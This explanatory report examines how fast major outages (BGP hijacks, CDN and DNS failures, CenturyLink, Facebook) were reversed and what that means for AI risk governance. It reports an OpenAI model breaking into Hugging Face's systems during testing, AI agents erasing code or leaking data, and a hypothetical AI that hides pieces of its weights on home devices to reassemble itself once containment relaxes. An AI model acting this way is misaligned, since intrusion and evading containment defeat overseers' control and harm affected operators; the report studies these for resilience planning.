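# How fast large internet and infrastructure outages have actually been reversed

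## What it means to reverse an outage, and why it matters for AI risk

An outage is a period in which a service people rely on is unavailable or badly degraded. The service may be a website, a card-payment network, a hospital's records system or a regional power grid. Nearly all of these now run on software, so a mistyped setting or an intruder with a stolen password can stop them, just as a fire can. Reversing an outage means restoring the service and repairing any damage the failure caused. Operators, regulators and investigators have published timelines for many of the largest failures, so recovery times are fairly well documented.

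Engineers reverse faulty software changes every working day, mostly before a customer notices. An exact copy of last week's software costs almost nothing to keep, so an engineer who breaks a system can put the earlier version back, and one who loses data can restore it from a backup. Many people therefore assume that outages can be reversed quickly, and that damage done through computers, though it may be disruptive and expensive, is less serious than damage to bodies, buildings or ecosystems, which nobody can restore from a copy. It is less clear that the largest failures, or those in which someone is working against the repair, can be reversed as easily.

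How quickly outages can be reversed matters for AI risk because much of the harm that people fear from AI systems would be done through computers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. If operators can undo such damage in an afternoon, companies and regulators can accept some failures and learn from them, but if some of the damage takes months to undo or is permanent, they have reason to spend far more on prevention.

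### Where AI governance depends on reversibility

Reversibility already appears, under other names, in texts that rank AI risks by severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides which capabilities need safeguards before it releases or even finishes a model. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that "once realized, its severe harms are immediately felt", or those harms "are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

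Because the criterion joins its two conditions with "or", a harm that people feel at once qualifies even if they later repair all of it, while one that builds up slowly qualifies only if there is no feasible way to recover from it. Capabilities that miss any of the five criteria can still become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting the same thresholds for them. For tracked capabilities, OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the "High" threshold, and at the "Critical" threshold it is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

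Cybersecurity is a Tracked Category, so OpenAI has already judged that severe harm through hacking can be instantaneous or irremediable. The framework's entry describes a catastrophe in which a single actor hacks military or industrial systems, but it does not estimate how long repairs would take. That judgement now has practical effects. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development, and was pausing internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting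 the framework, so the wording of the fifth criterion, which dates from April 2025, may change.

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". It also counts if it leads to death or serious harm to health, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, none of which has to be irreversible. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the definition, and *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a copy of the European Commission's draft guidance on such incidents, gives the same wording for infrastructure disruption.

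If a faulty AI system cut off a city's water for three weeks and the operators then fully restored it, the outage would not count as a serious incident under a literal reading of the infrastructure clause. It might count under another clause if people fell ill or property was damaged. The infrastructure clause covers almost no outages if the interruption itself must be irreversible, since almost every interruption ends, but it covers many large ones if the permanent loss of some data or equipment is enough.

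The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes the difficulty of recovery part of its definition of loss of control. At least one general-purpose AI system must come to "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes this wording and bases a response plan on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A scenario with a known but extremely costly way to regain control would meet the first definition but arguably not the second.

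These terms mean different things. "Irremediable" concerns whether a feasible remedy exists, "irreversible" concerns the state of things afterwards, and "extremely costly" concerns the price. None of them has a set threshold in hours or dollars. Measured recovery times are some of the better evidence for choosing thresholds, provided it is clear what was measured.

### Why one outage has several durations

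The time it takes to reverse a failure can be measured to several points: when engineers find the cause, when they stop the damage from spreading, when service is partially restored, and when it is fully restored. Partial restoration means a substantial share of users have service again. Full restoration means all functions work normally and the backlog is clear. Anything that never comes back, such as data, equipment or lives, is a permanent loss and has no recovery time.

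An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A company runs the ordering software for 900 pharmacies. On the morning of 2 March, it installs a faulty update that takes the service down and starts overwriting stock records.

| Time | Event | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | The faulty update goes live | 0 |
| 2 March, 09:10 | An alarm alerts the engineers | 10 minutes |
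| 2 March, 09:50 | The engineers trace the fault to the update | 50 minutes |
| 2 March, 10:10 | They withdraw the update, and the overwriting stops | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 2 March, 11:00 | 855 pharmacies can order again (partial restoration) | 2 hours |
| 4 March, 09:00 | Technicians finish repairing terminals at the other 45 | 2 days |
| 2 May | Staff finish correcting stock and billing records (full restoration) | 2 months |
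| Never | 300 orders of which no copy exists (permanent loss) | – |

The company's status page may list this outage as two hours long, a newspaper may report two days, and the insurer, which paid for the clerks who spent the spring correcting records, may put it at two months. All three can be correct because they time the outage differently. Comparing one company's two hours with another's two months therefore doesn't show which recovered faster unless both were timed the same way.

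The choice of clock also affects how much weight the slow cases get. All 900 pharmacies were without service for the first two hours, which makes 1,800 pharmacy-hours. The last 45 waited another 46 hours, which adds 2,070. So more than half of the lost service came from 5 per cent of the pharmacies, after the end time that most reports would give for the outage.

It can be just as hard to say when an outage started. In an accident, the clock usually starts with the faulty change. In an attack, the intruder may have been inside for weeks before anything visibly failed, and the operator has to work out how far back the damage goes before it can trust any copy of its data. Quick detection therefore helps a lot. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for its most capable models is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20 per cent more computing, but it was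 not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, as Constantin reported.

The stages also do not always follow the order in the table. Engineers sometimes restart a service before they know why it stopped, and it fails again. Stopping the damage can also make the outage larger for a while. A company that finds an intruder encrypting its files will often disconnect healthy machines as well, which cuts off customers who still had service.

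### The systems that fail, and the tools for repairing them

When someone types a web address, their computer usually starts by using the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. DNS works like a phone's contact list. Someone who loses the list can't call their friends, even though the friends' phones still work. To save time, computers along the way keep a copy of each answer for a period that the name's owner sets, commonly between a minute and a day, so a wrong answer can linger after the owner has corrected it.

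Equipment can reach an internet address only if it has a route to it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. Each network announces its own addresses to its neighbours, which pass the announcement on, so that within minutes equipment all over the world has a path. A network that withdraws its announcements is like a town that takes down every road sign pointing to it. The houses are still standing, but visitors can't find the way, and neither can a repair crew coming from outside. A mistaken announcement spreads about as fast as a correct one, and so does the correction, if the operator can still send it.

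Many websites pay a content delivery network (CDN) to respond to visitors on their behalf. A CDN is a company with servers in many cities that keep copies of a site's pages close to its users and filter out hostile traffic. This makes pages load faster and protects small sites from a flood of visitors. But one mistake at the CDN can take thousands of websites offline at once, and their owners can do little except wait, because the fault isn't in their own servers.

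Operators configure and command the equipment that carries each of these services through a set of systems called the control plane. It works like a railway's signal box, which controls where the trains go. If the signal box loses power, trains may keep rolling for a time, but nobody can switch them to another track. Most repairs are themselves commands, so if a fault takes out the control plane along with the service, engineers may know exactly what is wrong but have no way to send the fix to the equipment.

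They first try rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier configuration or software version known to work. Rollback requires an earlier version that is still compatible with the rest of the system and a working way to install it. It restores the program but does not reverse the program's effects. If a faulty update to a phone's photo app deletes pictures, reinstalling the previous version does not bring them back. In the pharmacy example, rollback stopped the overwriting after 70 minutes but did not restore the records already overwritten.

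For those the company needs a backup, a separate copy of data made at a particular time. Someone who copies their phone's photos to an external drive every Sunday and destroys the phone on Friday can recover everything up to Sunday but loses the five days since. Organisations lose recent data in the same way, and they also face a delay that households rarely notice, because copying large amounts of data back takes time. Moving 100 terabytes, a moderate amount for a hospital group, over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours at full speed, and restorations seldom run at full speed. The copy also has to be out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. Attackers use malicious software called ransomware to encrypt data and then demand payment for the key. A backup drive that stays plugged into the computer offers little protection, because the ransomware can encrypt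 it too.

### How the choice of cases shapes the record

The outages compared below, such as Facebook's disappearance from the internet in 2021 and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, are large and well documented, and the operator or an official body has published an account of each. The published account is the most important criterion, because press reports written on the day tend to stop at partial restoration. A detailed later account is often the only record of when the backlog was cleared or what was permanently lost.

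Choosing cases in this way can make recovery look either slower or faster than it usually is. An engineer who spots a bad change after ninety seconds and reverses it does not write a public report. Such events are almost certainly the great majority, and leaving them out makes recovery look slower. Other omissions make it look faster. The operators that publish careful accounts are mostly large firms with engineers on duty through the night, while a small town's waterworks with one part-time technician may struggle for weeks and be covered only in the local paper. Businesses that never recover have no staff left to write an account, and armed forces rarely describe their own failures. Operators also choose which measure of an outage's duration to report, and they have a commercial interest in the shorter one, so their accounts are worth comparing with a regulator's wherever one exists.

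Size has a less predictable effect. A large failure involves more machines and more complicated dependencies, which slows the repair. But executives, suppliers and sometimes governments also get involved, and they can assign hundreds of people to a problem that a smaller victim would have to fix alone.

These outages cannot show how often rollback works or how long recovery takes on average, because any average would mostly reflect how the outages were picked. They are still useful for identifying which obstacles arise and how long each one delayed operators who were mostly competent and well funded. A single well-documented outage that lasted for weeks is also enough to refute the strong form of the assumption, that people can always undo digital damage within hours.

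## The case that digital damage is quickly undone, and the case that it is not

The argument that digital damage is quickly undone comes mostly from people who study cyberwar and insurance, while the opposing argument comes mainly from people who study industrial accidents and AI. The two groups seldom answer each other. Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who used to head an insurance-data business, has quantified the optimistic view.

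### The evidence for quick reversal

*How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) argues that cyberattacks differ from missiles and bombs above all in how easily people can undo the damage. In *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks*, a short opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Johansmeyer ranks attacks by how permanent their damage is. Nuclear strikes are the most permanent, followed by artillery and small arms, whose damage is still visible in Sarajevo and Mostar after three decades. Cyberattacks are the easiest to reverse. His main evidence is a comparison of two attacks on energy companies.

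| | Colonial Pipeline, United States | Syvash wind farm, Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Ransomware from the criminal group DarkSide, 7 May 2021 | Missile strike, 3 March 2022 |
| Time out of service | 5 days | More than 9 months by mid-December 2022, and continuing |
| Insured loss | About $10 million | Several hundred million dollars (estimate) |
| Attacker's conduct afterwards | Helped to reverse the damage once paid | Occupied the site |

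By mid-December 2022 the wind farm had been idle about 57 times as long as the pipeline. Johansmeyer estimates that their insured losses differed by a factor of twenty.

Neither duration accurately measures how long repair took, though. Colonial's service after five days was closer to partially than fully restored, since Johansmeyer accepts that temporary workarounds and less visible problems usually last longer. At Syvash, the owner could not start repairs while an army held the site, so most of the nine months reflects the occupation. The turbine maker Vestas was also warning of parts shortages. Crews can't repair equipment they can't reach, whether a missile or a hacker disabled it, so the delay at Syvash is partly a problem that digital systems can have too.

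The insured losses are also only a rough guide, because they leave out whatever drivers and fuel stations on the US East Coast lost during the shortage, and because the Syvash figure was an estimate for a site that no insurer could inspect.

Colonial's attacker was also unusually cooperative. DarkSide wanted money, initially $5 million, and had a reason to help once it was paid. Johansmeyer concedes that a hostile state would be less cooperative and that recovery would then take longer. He points to WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks of 2017 in which victims had to recover without the attackers' help, and says that most could largely operate again "within weeks". That is still much faster than Syvash, but several times slower than Colonial. He also allows that two attacks may not be enough to reshape strategy. The comparison illustrates his claim but is a weak test of it, because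 there is only one case of each kind and the two differ in motive, country and type of equipment.

Based on the comparison, Johansmeyer wants governments to put more of their spending into recovery. They have mostly relied on deterrence, which means threatening an enemy with unbearable harm, and he thinks this makes little sense against damage that people can repair in days. The political scientist Erik Gartzke, whom he quotes, argued similarly in 2013 that an attacker gains little leverage from damage that is quick to fix.

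He also relies on the security scholar Max Smeets, who wrote that cyberweapons have a "short-lived or temporary ability to effectively cause harm". This supports his argument less than it seems to, because a weapon can stop working within weeks, once software makers fix the flaw it used, and still leave damage that lasts for years.

Some fear that an attack on the power grid would cause damage that could not be quickly undone. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers cut off electricity to 93 million people, costing between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) calls a cyber-induced blackout affecting tens of millions "highly improbable" and thinks civil unrest very unlikely even if one occurred. He searched a Council on Foreign Relations database of 873 cyber operations between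 2005 and 2023 and found only eight in which attackers destroyed data or sabotaged operations at energy facilities. The most damaging attack on a grid, in Ukraine in 2015, cut power to 230,000 people for one to six hours.

Because no hacker has yet blacked out a large region, Johansmeyer looks at blackouts with other causes. In 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power for at least 29 hours. The blackout cost under $10 billion, and New York stayed calm. Hurricane Ida cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana in 2021, many of them for over a week in extreme heat and during the pandemic, again without unrest. The exception is the 25-hour New York blackout of 1977, when looting and rioting may have caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage. Johansmeyer attributes them to already intense grievances. He counts only 22 cases of unrest after disasters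 worldwide since 1970, though two earlier studies counted 176 and 225.

This is decent evidence about how people behave during a blackout. It is less useful for judging how long a blackout would last or how much harm it would do, because a good deal of permanent loss can occur without unrest. More than 80 people died as a direct or indirect result of Hurricane Ida, some of them from the heat, in a state where nobody rioted.

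Johansmeyer, objecting to the Lloyd's figures, finds it hard to see how a blackout affecting about twice as many people as the one in 2003 could cost more than 24 times as much. But losses depend on how long the power is off as well as on how many people lose it. If losses grew in proportion to both, a two-week blackout affecting 93 million people would cost about 22 times as much as a 29-hour blackout affecting 50 million. The gap is implausible only if engineers could restore power in a day or two, which is disputed.

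Johansmeyer's argument is complicated by an April 2022 attack in which hackers targeted Ukraine's grid again, this time with malware built to hinder restoration. The attack failed, but it could have cut off power to 2 million people. Johansmeyer still doubts that such an outage would last a week, arguing that cyber disruption tends to be local and easier to remedy than storm damage. He may well be right, but his evidence comes from outages in which the attackers had not succeeded in obstructing the repair.

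The rarity of past attacks has become a weaker guide to how often they will happen. The database stops in 2023, well before the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. More capable attackers could make such attacks more frequent without changing how long each one takes to repair.

### When the system at fault is an AI

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, is similarly optimistic about AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Mueller (2025) argues that the idea of an all-capable machine is an illusion that distracts from practical governance. He says people have recognised and corrected misalignments, cases in which an AI system pursued something other than what its makers intended. In the university's news story about the paper, Malone reports Mueller's view that computer scientists can reprogram a machine if it does something wrong. According to the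 story, AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own, and separate fields should have separate rules, with doctors regulating medical AI, for instance.

Mueller is right that developers routinely retrain or withdraw models that behave badly. But reprogramming a model is a form of rollback, so it does not restore files the model has already deleted. The misalignments that people noticed and fixed are also a biased sample, because they leave out any that people missed. Reprogramming also assumes that the developers still control the machine.

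Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control over an AI system into containment, threat neutralization and recovery. Containment means cutting the system off from what it needs to operate, which could be data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. Neutralization means removing the system or making it harmless. Recovery, in which people restore service and repair the damage, comes last. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a similar order for ordinary computer intrusions, where defenders evict the intruder before they rebuild, so the order does not depend on any special theory of AI.

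The order matters because containment is itself an outage. In the mildest of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response, operators shut down at most a single data centre. In the middle class they disconnect cloud regions or parts of national networks, and in the most severe they turn off power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to avoid something worse. Restoring the networks while the AI system is still intact somewhere "resets the clock", as he puts it, to where things stood before containment. So the length of the outage depends on how long people take to become confident that the threat has gone, and repairing the original damage may take up only a small part of the outage.

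Suppose, using invented numbers, that clearing a network takes two weeks, and that one attempt in three misses something and the defenders have to disconnect everything and start again. On average they will need 1.5 attempts, or three weeks. If two attempts in three miss something, the average rises to six weeks, even though the repair work on each machine is the same.

Gruetzemacher thinks some incidents would go differently. He separates accidental loss of control, in which many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Breaking the link between the systems usually ends the runaway behaviour, and operators can then reset quickly, perhaps after running the systems in a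 restricted "safe mode" for a while. For adversarial cases he recommends measures that stay in place until someone has verified that lifting them is safe.

Gruetzemacher gives a hypothetical example of why verification might be hard. An AI system splits up its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and hides the pieces on many people's home devices. A small program then monitors the news and reassembles the system when the authorities seem to be relaxing containment. He admits that this would need excessive computation and would run slowly, and no incident he cites has gone that far.

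He also concedes that containment alone is enough to begin recovery. A country could, for example, restore electricity while leaving its networks disconnected, or replace the networks and computers altogether. Removing the threat first would make recovery much easier and less painful. Some services could therefore return early, but probably not the connected ones on which most of the others now depend. It is unclear how much that would help, and his framework has no estimates of recovery times that would answer the question.

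### Accidents that move faster than their operators

An outage can also be hard to reverse when nobody is resisting the repair. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will produce serious accidents however good their safety devices are, because they are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that each part depends on the next with so little slack that operators have hardly any time or spare capacity to catch an error. For example, a shop with a week's stock can keep serving customers for days after its ordering system fails, while a shop that orders every night for the next morning cannot.

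Brian Jackson, a researcher at the think tank RAND, applies this to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He points out that companies are installing agents in systems that were already complex and tightly coupled. Agents are unpredictable and act faster than people, and the surrounding systems are more interconnected than when Perrow wrote. Jackson concludes that everyone should expect "normal AI accidents". News reports already describe agents that erased a company's code or leaked sensitive data, and AI-assisted software changes that caused outages at Amazon. In the consultancy Deloitte's 2026 survey of firms already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

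Operators may not understand what has happened until the damage has spread, and they can't safely undo a change they haven't identified. If two faults that are harmless on their own combine to cause a failure, reversing only one might not be enough, and reversing the wrong thing could make the outage worse.

However, Perrow's theory deals mainly with why accidents happen, and less with how long their effects last. Coupling can help operators once they know the fix, since a correction travels through a connected network as fast as the error did. Jackson himself describes the costs of AI incidents so far as relatively modest and borne largely by the organisations that caused them, which is roughly what Johansmeyer would predict.

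Jackson's estimates of what larger accidents might cost rely on *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2025), which he wrote with a RAND colleague. The report builds scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. According to Jackson, the scenarios cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and all fall well below a national or global catastrophe. He also uses the report to help estimate the costs of past events, including the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which he puts at more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

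RAND describes an October 2025 report, evidently this one, as exploring when the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response justify their costs. The answer depends heavily on how reversible the damage is. For example, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a $13 billion accident pays for itself if the accident would otherwise have at least about a 1.5 per cent chance of happening each year. If quicker recovery could hold the loss to $1.3 billion, that chance would have to be at least about 15 per cent.

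Estimating the cost of a hypothetical outage from a past one assumes that recovery would take about as long. But the past recovery may have been quick partly because of luck, such as an attacker who took the ransom and handed over the decryption key. Dollar totals can hide this assumption, because a brief failure at millions of firms and a long one at a few hospitals may cost the same.

Jackson worries more that accidents will add up. None of them would be a catastrophe, but together they could cancel most of what a country gains from AI, and small differences in recovery would then matter a great deal. If AI brings gains of 100 and accidents cause losses of 90, the net gain is 10. A country that recovers slightly faster and cuts its losses by 5 per cent keeps 14.5, which is 45 per cent more. Jackson uses a similar 5 per cent advantage to show how a country that adopts AI later could eventually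 overtake the leader.

He proposes loosening the coupling between systems and leaving enough slack for people to notice trouble before it spreads. He acknowledges that this is difficult because some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on tight coupling and fast reactions. A firm that has a person check every action an AI agent takes loses much of the reason for using the agent.

### The questions on which the two cases part

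Johansmeyer, Gruetzemacher and Jackson all want more spending on recovery, but for different reasons. Johansmeyer thinks it is worthwhile because the damage is repairable. Jackson thinks some accidents will happen despite any prevention, and Gruetzemacher wants societies to be able to survive the shutdowns that containment would require. They would probably also agree that a company can reverse a faulty software change in minutes when everything it needs still works. They disagree about how often something it needs will be missing. That disagreement can be divided into seven practical questions.

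| Question | If the answer favours quick recovery | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Can operators still reach their equipment? | They send the correction as they would any other command | The fault has cut off the control plane, and they must find another way in |
| Does the service restart once the fault is gone? | Users return as soon as engineers remove the cause | Overload keeps the service down after its trigger has gone |
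| Can operators make the repair remotely? | One corrected file reaches every machine | Technicians must work on machines one at a time |
| Are the data and backups intact? | Staff restore a recent copy | They rebuild records by hand, or lose them |
| Is the hardware intact? | Only software needs repair | The owner must order, ship and install replacements |
| Does the harm end when service returns? | Users have lost some hours | Some have lost their health, their savings or their secrets |
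| Has the adversary gone? | There never was one, or it left after a payment | It is still inside, and undoes the repairs |

Colonial's five-day recovery depended on favourable answers to most of these questions at once, and one bad answer is enough to make a recovery slow. If each of the seven obstacles occurred in one large outage in ten, independently of the others, only 48 per cent of large outages would avoid them all. The one-in-ten rate is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rates.

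Johansmeyer has a fair reply to this arithmetic. An obstacle to full restoration need not prevent partial restoration, and Johansmeyer stresses that an organisation that can still function at a reduced level has more time to finish the repair. A hospital without its records system, for example, can treat patients using paper records. How much this helps depends on the service and on how long people can keep up the substitute.

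Assuming that the obstacles are independent probably favors the optimists too much in one respect. In an accident, whether the backups survive may have little to do with whether engineers can log in. But an attacker can choose to make both fail, and the people who wrote the 2022 malware for Ukraine's grid had already begun to target the repair.

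## Can operators still reach their own equipment? Routing, DNS and CDN failures

Engineers make most repairs to a network by sending commands over that same network. If the commands get through, they only have to work out what to send; otherwise, someone has to travel to the equipment. Routing, DNS and CDN failures are a good test of how much this matters, because many of them started in much the same way, with one wrong setting that spread within seconds or minutes, but operators' access to their own equipment varied widely.

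### Faults that operators reversed within hours

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and diverted YouTube's traffic from around the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs the incident to the minute. YouTube was announcing a route to a block of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 of them, including all three that youtube.com pointed to, and under BGP routers use the route to the smaller block. PCCW Global, a carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, passed the announcement on at 18:47 UTC, and it finished spreading within two minutes.

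YouTube's engineers could still control their own routers, though not Pakistan Telecom's. After 80 minutes they announced the same block of 256 addresses, which recovered part of the traffic. Eleven minutes later they announced the block's two halves, which would have recovered the rest if every network had accepted them, but many networks ignore routes to blocks that small. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 105 of the networks that share their routing tables with it had a route to the full block, and only 21 had a route to the half it looked up. The hijack ended at 21:01, two hours and 14 minutes after it began, when PCCW withdrew the false routes.

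Fastly, a CDN company, recovered faster from its outage of 8 June 2021. On 12 May its engineers had installed software with a bug that only a particular combination of customer settings could trigger. At 09:47 UTC on 8 June a customer made a valid change that included this combination, and 85 per cent of Fastly's network began returning errors. According to Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, monitoring detected the disruption within a minute. Engineers identified the customer's settings after 40 minutes and disabled them, and nine minutes later 95 per cent of the network was working normally.

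Even with a timeline this good, it is hard to say when the outage ended. At 10:36, 95 per cent of the network was back, but Rockwell says the affected services were only beginning to recover. Most had recovered by 11:00, and Fastly counted the incident as mitigated at 12:35. Medina, in *Inside the Fastly Outage*, an analysis from the monitoring firm ThousandEyes, puts the end at about 10:50, as seen from outside Fastly. Fastly started installing a permanent fix for the bug at 17:25, after customers' service had been restored.

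Cloudflare, another CDN company, had three large outages in 2025. The first affected 1.1.1.1, its free DNS lookup service. According to Cloudflare, a configuration change on 6 June wrongly listed the addresses of 1.1.1.1 under a different service that was not yet in use. The mistake had no effect at first, so it set off no alarm. On 14 July engineers made a second change to the unused service, which activated the mistake, and Cloudflare's data centres worldwide stopped announcing routes to 1.1.1.1.

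According to Xcitium's *Millions Affected*, a security company's summary of the incident, lookups began failing at 21:52 UTC, alarms followed at 22:01, and engineers restored the old configuration at 22:20. That brought back only about three-quarters of the traffic, because automated systems had removed the necessary address settings from nearly a quarter of the servers. Engineers reinstalled the settings, and service was fully back at 22:54, 62 minutes after the failures began.

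The outage of 18 November took much longer to fix, although the fault was no more complicated. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a bug in how it generated a file that its servers use to recognise automated visitors. A change to database permissions doubled the size of the file, and the servers' software crashed because the file exceeded its size limit. The network began failing at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were bad, so service kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack.

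Cloudflare's engineers weren't confident that the file was to blame until 13:37. They stopped distributing new versions, installed an old one that worked, and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The after-effects lasted until 17:06. Hicks, in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, treats the incident as an example of how far one configuration change can spread through connected systems. Many customers couldn't log in because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed, so most of those who wanted to take their websites off Cloudflare couldn't do it.

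On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. The change exposed an old bug, and about 28 per cent of the web traffic passing through Cloudflare failed. Engineers reversed the setting through the same system, and the outage ended after 25 minutes.

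By May 2026 Cloudflare had completed "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme meant to make configuration changes safer. Releasing changes gradually lets engineers catch a mistake while it affects only a few machines. It can also slow the correction, so operators who adopt it usually want a faster route for emergencies, and that route can spread mistakes too.

The attack on Dyn in October 2016 was different because there was no bad change to reverse. Dyn ran DNS for other companies, including Twitter, Spotify and Reddit. An attacker flooded its servers with traffic from a large number of hijacked cameras, video recorders and other household devices. The first wave began at about 11:10 UTC on 21 October, and Dyn's engineers had it under control in a little over two hours. A second wave began at about 15:50. The engineers dealt with most of it in just over an hour, though some effects lingered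 until about 20:30. They recovered by filtering traffic and moving it between sites, which they could do because their commands still reached their equipment.

In all the other cases someone could identify a specific change, send a command to the equipment, and return to a state that had worked before. The change they reversed often wasn't the original mistake. Fastly's bug had been in place for 27 days and Cloudflare's July error for 38, so a copy of the system from the previous week would have contained the fault as well. Reversing the trigger was enough to restore service, and engineers could look for the older fault afterwards. Cloudflare's November outage was slow mainly because engineers needed more than two hours to identify the change. (The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 also began in DNS, but most of its length had another cause.)

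### Failures that locked operators out

Disconnecting a faulty machine does not always stop the damage. On 25 April 1997 a router at MAI Network Services, a small Virginia provider with the network number AS7007, announced that it was the best path to a large part of the internet. It had split the routes into small blocks, so other routers preferred them to the genuine ones, and traffic from many networks headed for a router that could not carry it. MAI's staff disconnected the router within about an hour. Other networks should then have dropped the false routes, but many of their routers kept passing them to one another for hours, and engineers at larger carriers had to filter them out. MAI could reach its own equipment throughout, but the routers that still held the false routes belonged to other companies.

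CenturyLink, a US telecommunications company, had a similar problem inside its own network in December 2018, and its engineers also couldn't log in to the equipment. The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019) describes the findings of investigators at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator. A faulty module in Denver generated four malformed packets (small units of data). Their headers looked valid, they were addressed to every connected device, and they had no expiry time. Each node that received one sent it on to all its neighbours, including the node it had come from. The packets multiplied until the nodes could neither carry customers' traffic nor respond to engineers.

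The malformed packets that caused CenturyLink's outage travelled over a channel built into the equipment for management traffic. The FCC concluded that the company could have prevented the outage or made it less severe by switching off features it wasn't using, according to *How Malformed Packets Caused CenturyLink's 37-Hour, Nationwide Outage*, an account reposted on Slashdot.

CenturyLink's *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event Multiple Markets NTM000022104021* (2018), a letter to customers, describes the search for the cause. The first sign of trouble came from New Orleans at 08:40 GMT on 27 December, and for the first few hours it looked like a local equipment fault. Engineers then suspected a device in San Antonio, but isolating it helped only a little and did not restore service. They could not troubleshoot many of the other sites remotely, so they sent technicians to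 Kansas City, New Orleans, Atlanta and Chicago. It took about 13 hours to regain a view of the equipment in Atlanta and Chicago.

Engineers eventually used logs and captured traffic to find the module in Denver, which had never raised an alarm. A technician removed it about 17 hours after the outage began, but this helped little because the packets were still circulating. More than three hours later, engineers began instructing nodes to ignore the packets and shutting down the channel that carried them. Some nodes still needed a technician to log in on site, and others needed new parts, several of which had to come from a depot. CenturyLink had told customers to expect service after about 24 hours, but restoring it took much longer.

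Sources differ on how long the outage lasted. According to the letter, most services were back at 21:36 GMT on 28 December, which gives the widely quoted 37 hours. According to the FCC's chronology, as reported by The Register, the last nodes were restored at 23:36 Eastern time that day, or 04:36 GMT on 29 December. The two times are exactly seven hours apart, the same as the winter difference between GMT and Denver time, so the letter may have labelled a local time as GMT. If so, the 37 hours should be 44. CenturyLink did not declare the incident over until about 56 hours after it began.

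According to the FCC, the outage affected up to 22 million customers in 39 states. CenturyLink said in its letter that 911 calls went through wherever it was the emergency provider, though some arrived without the caller's location. But the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage* reports that at least 13,000 emergency calls failed in that state alone during the nearly 50-hour outage. Investigators found no deaths in this case, though they have linked deaths to failed emergency calls in other cases.

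Facebook locked itself out of its own equipment on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to check the available capacity on the backbone, the private network that joins the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of it. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook answers DNS queries from smaller sites around the world, which were set to withdraw their routes if they lost contact with the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a fault, because users then go to another, but this time every site lost contact at once and withdrew its routes.

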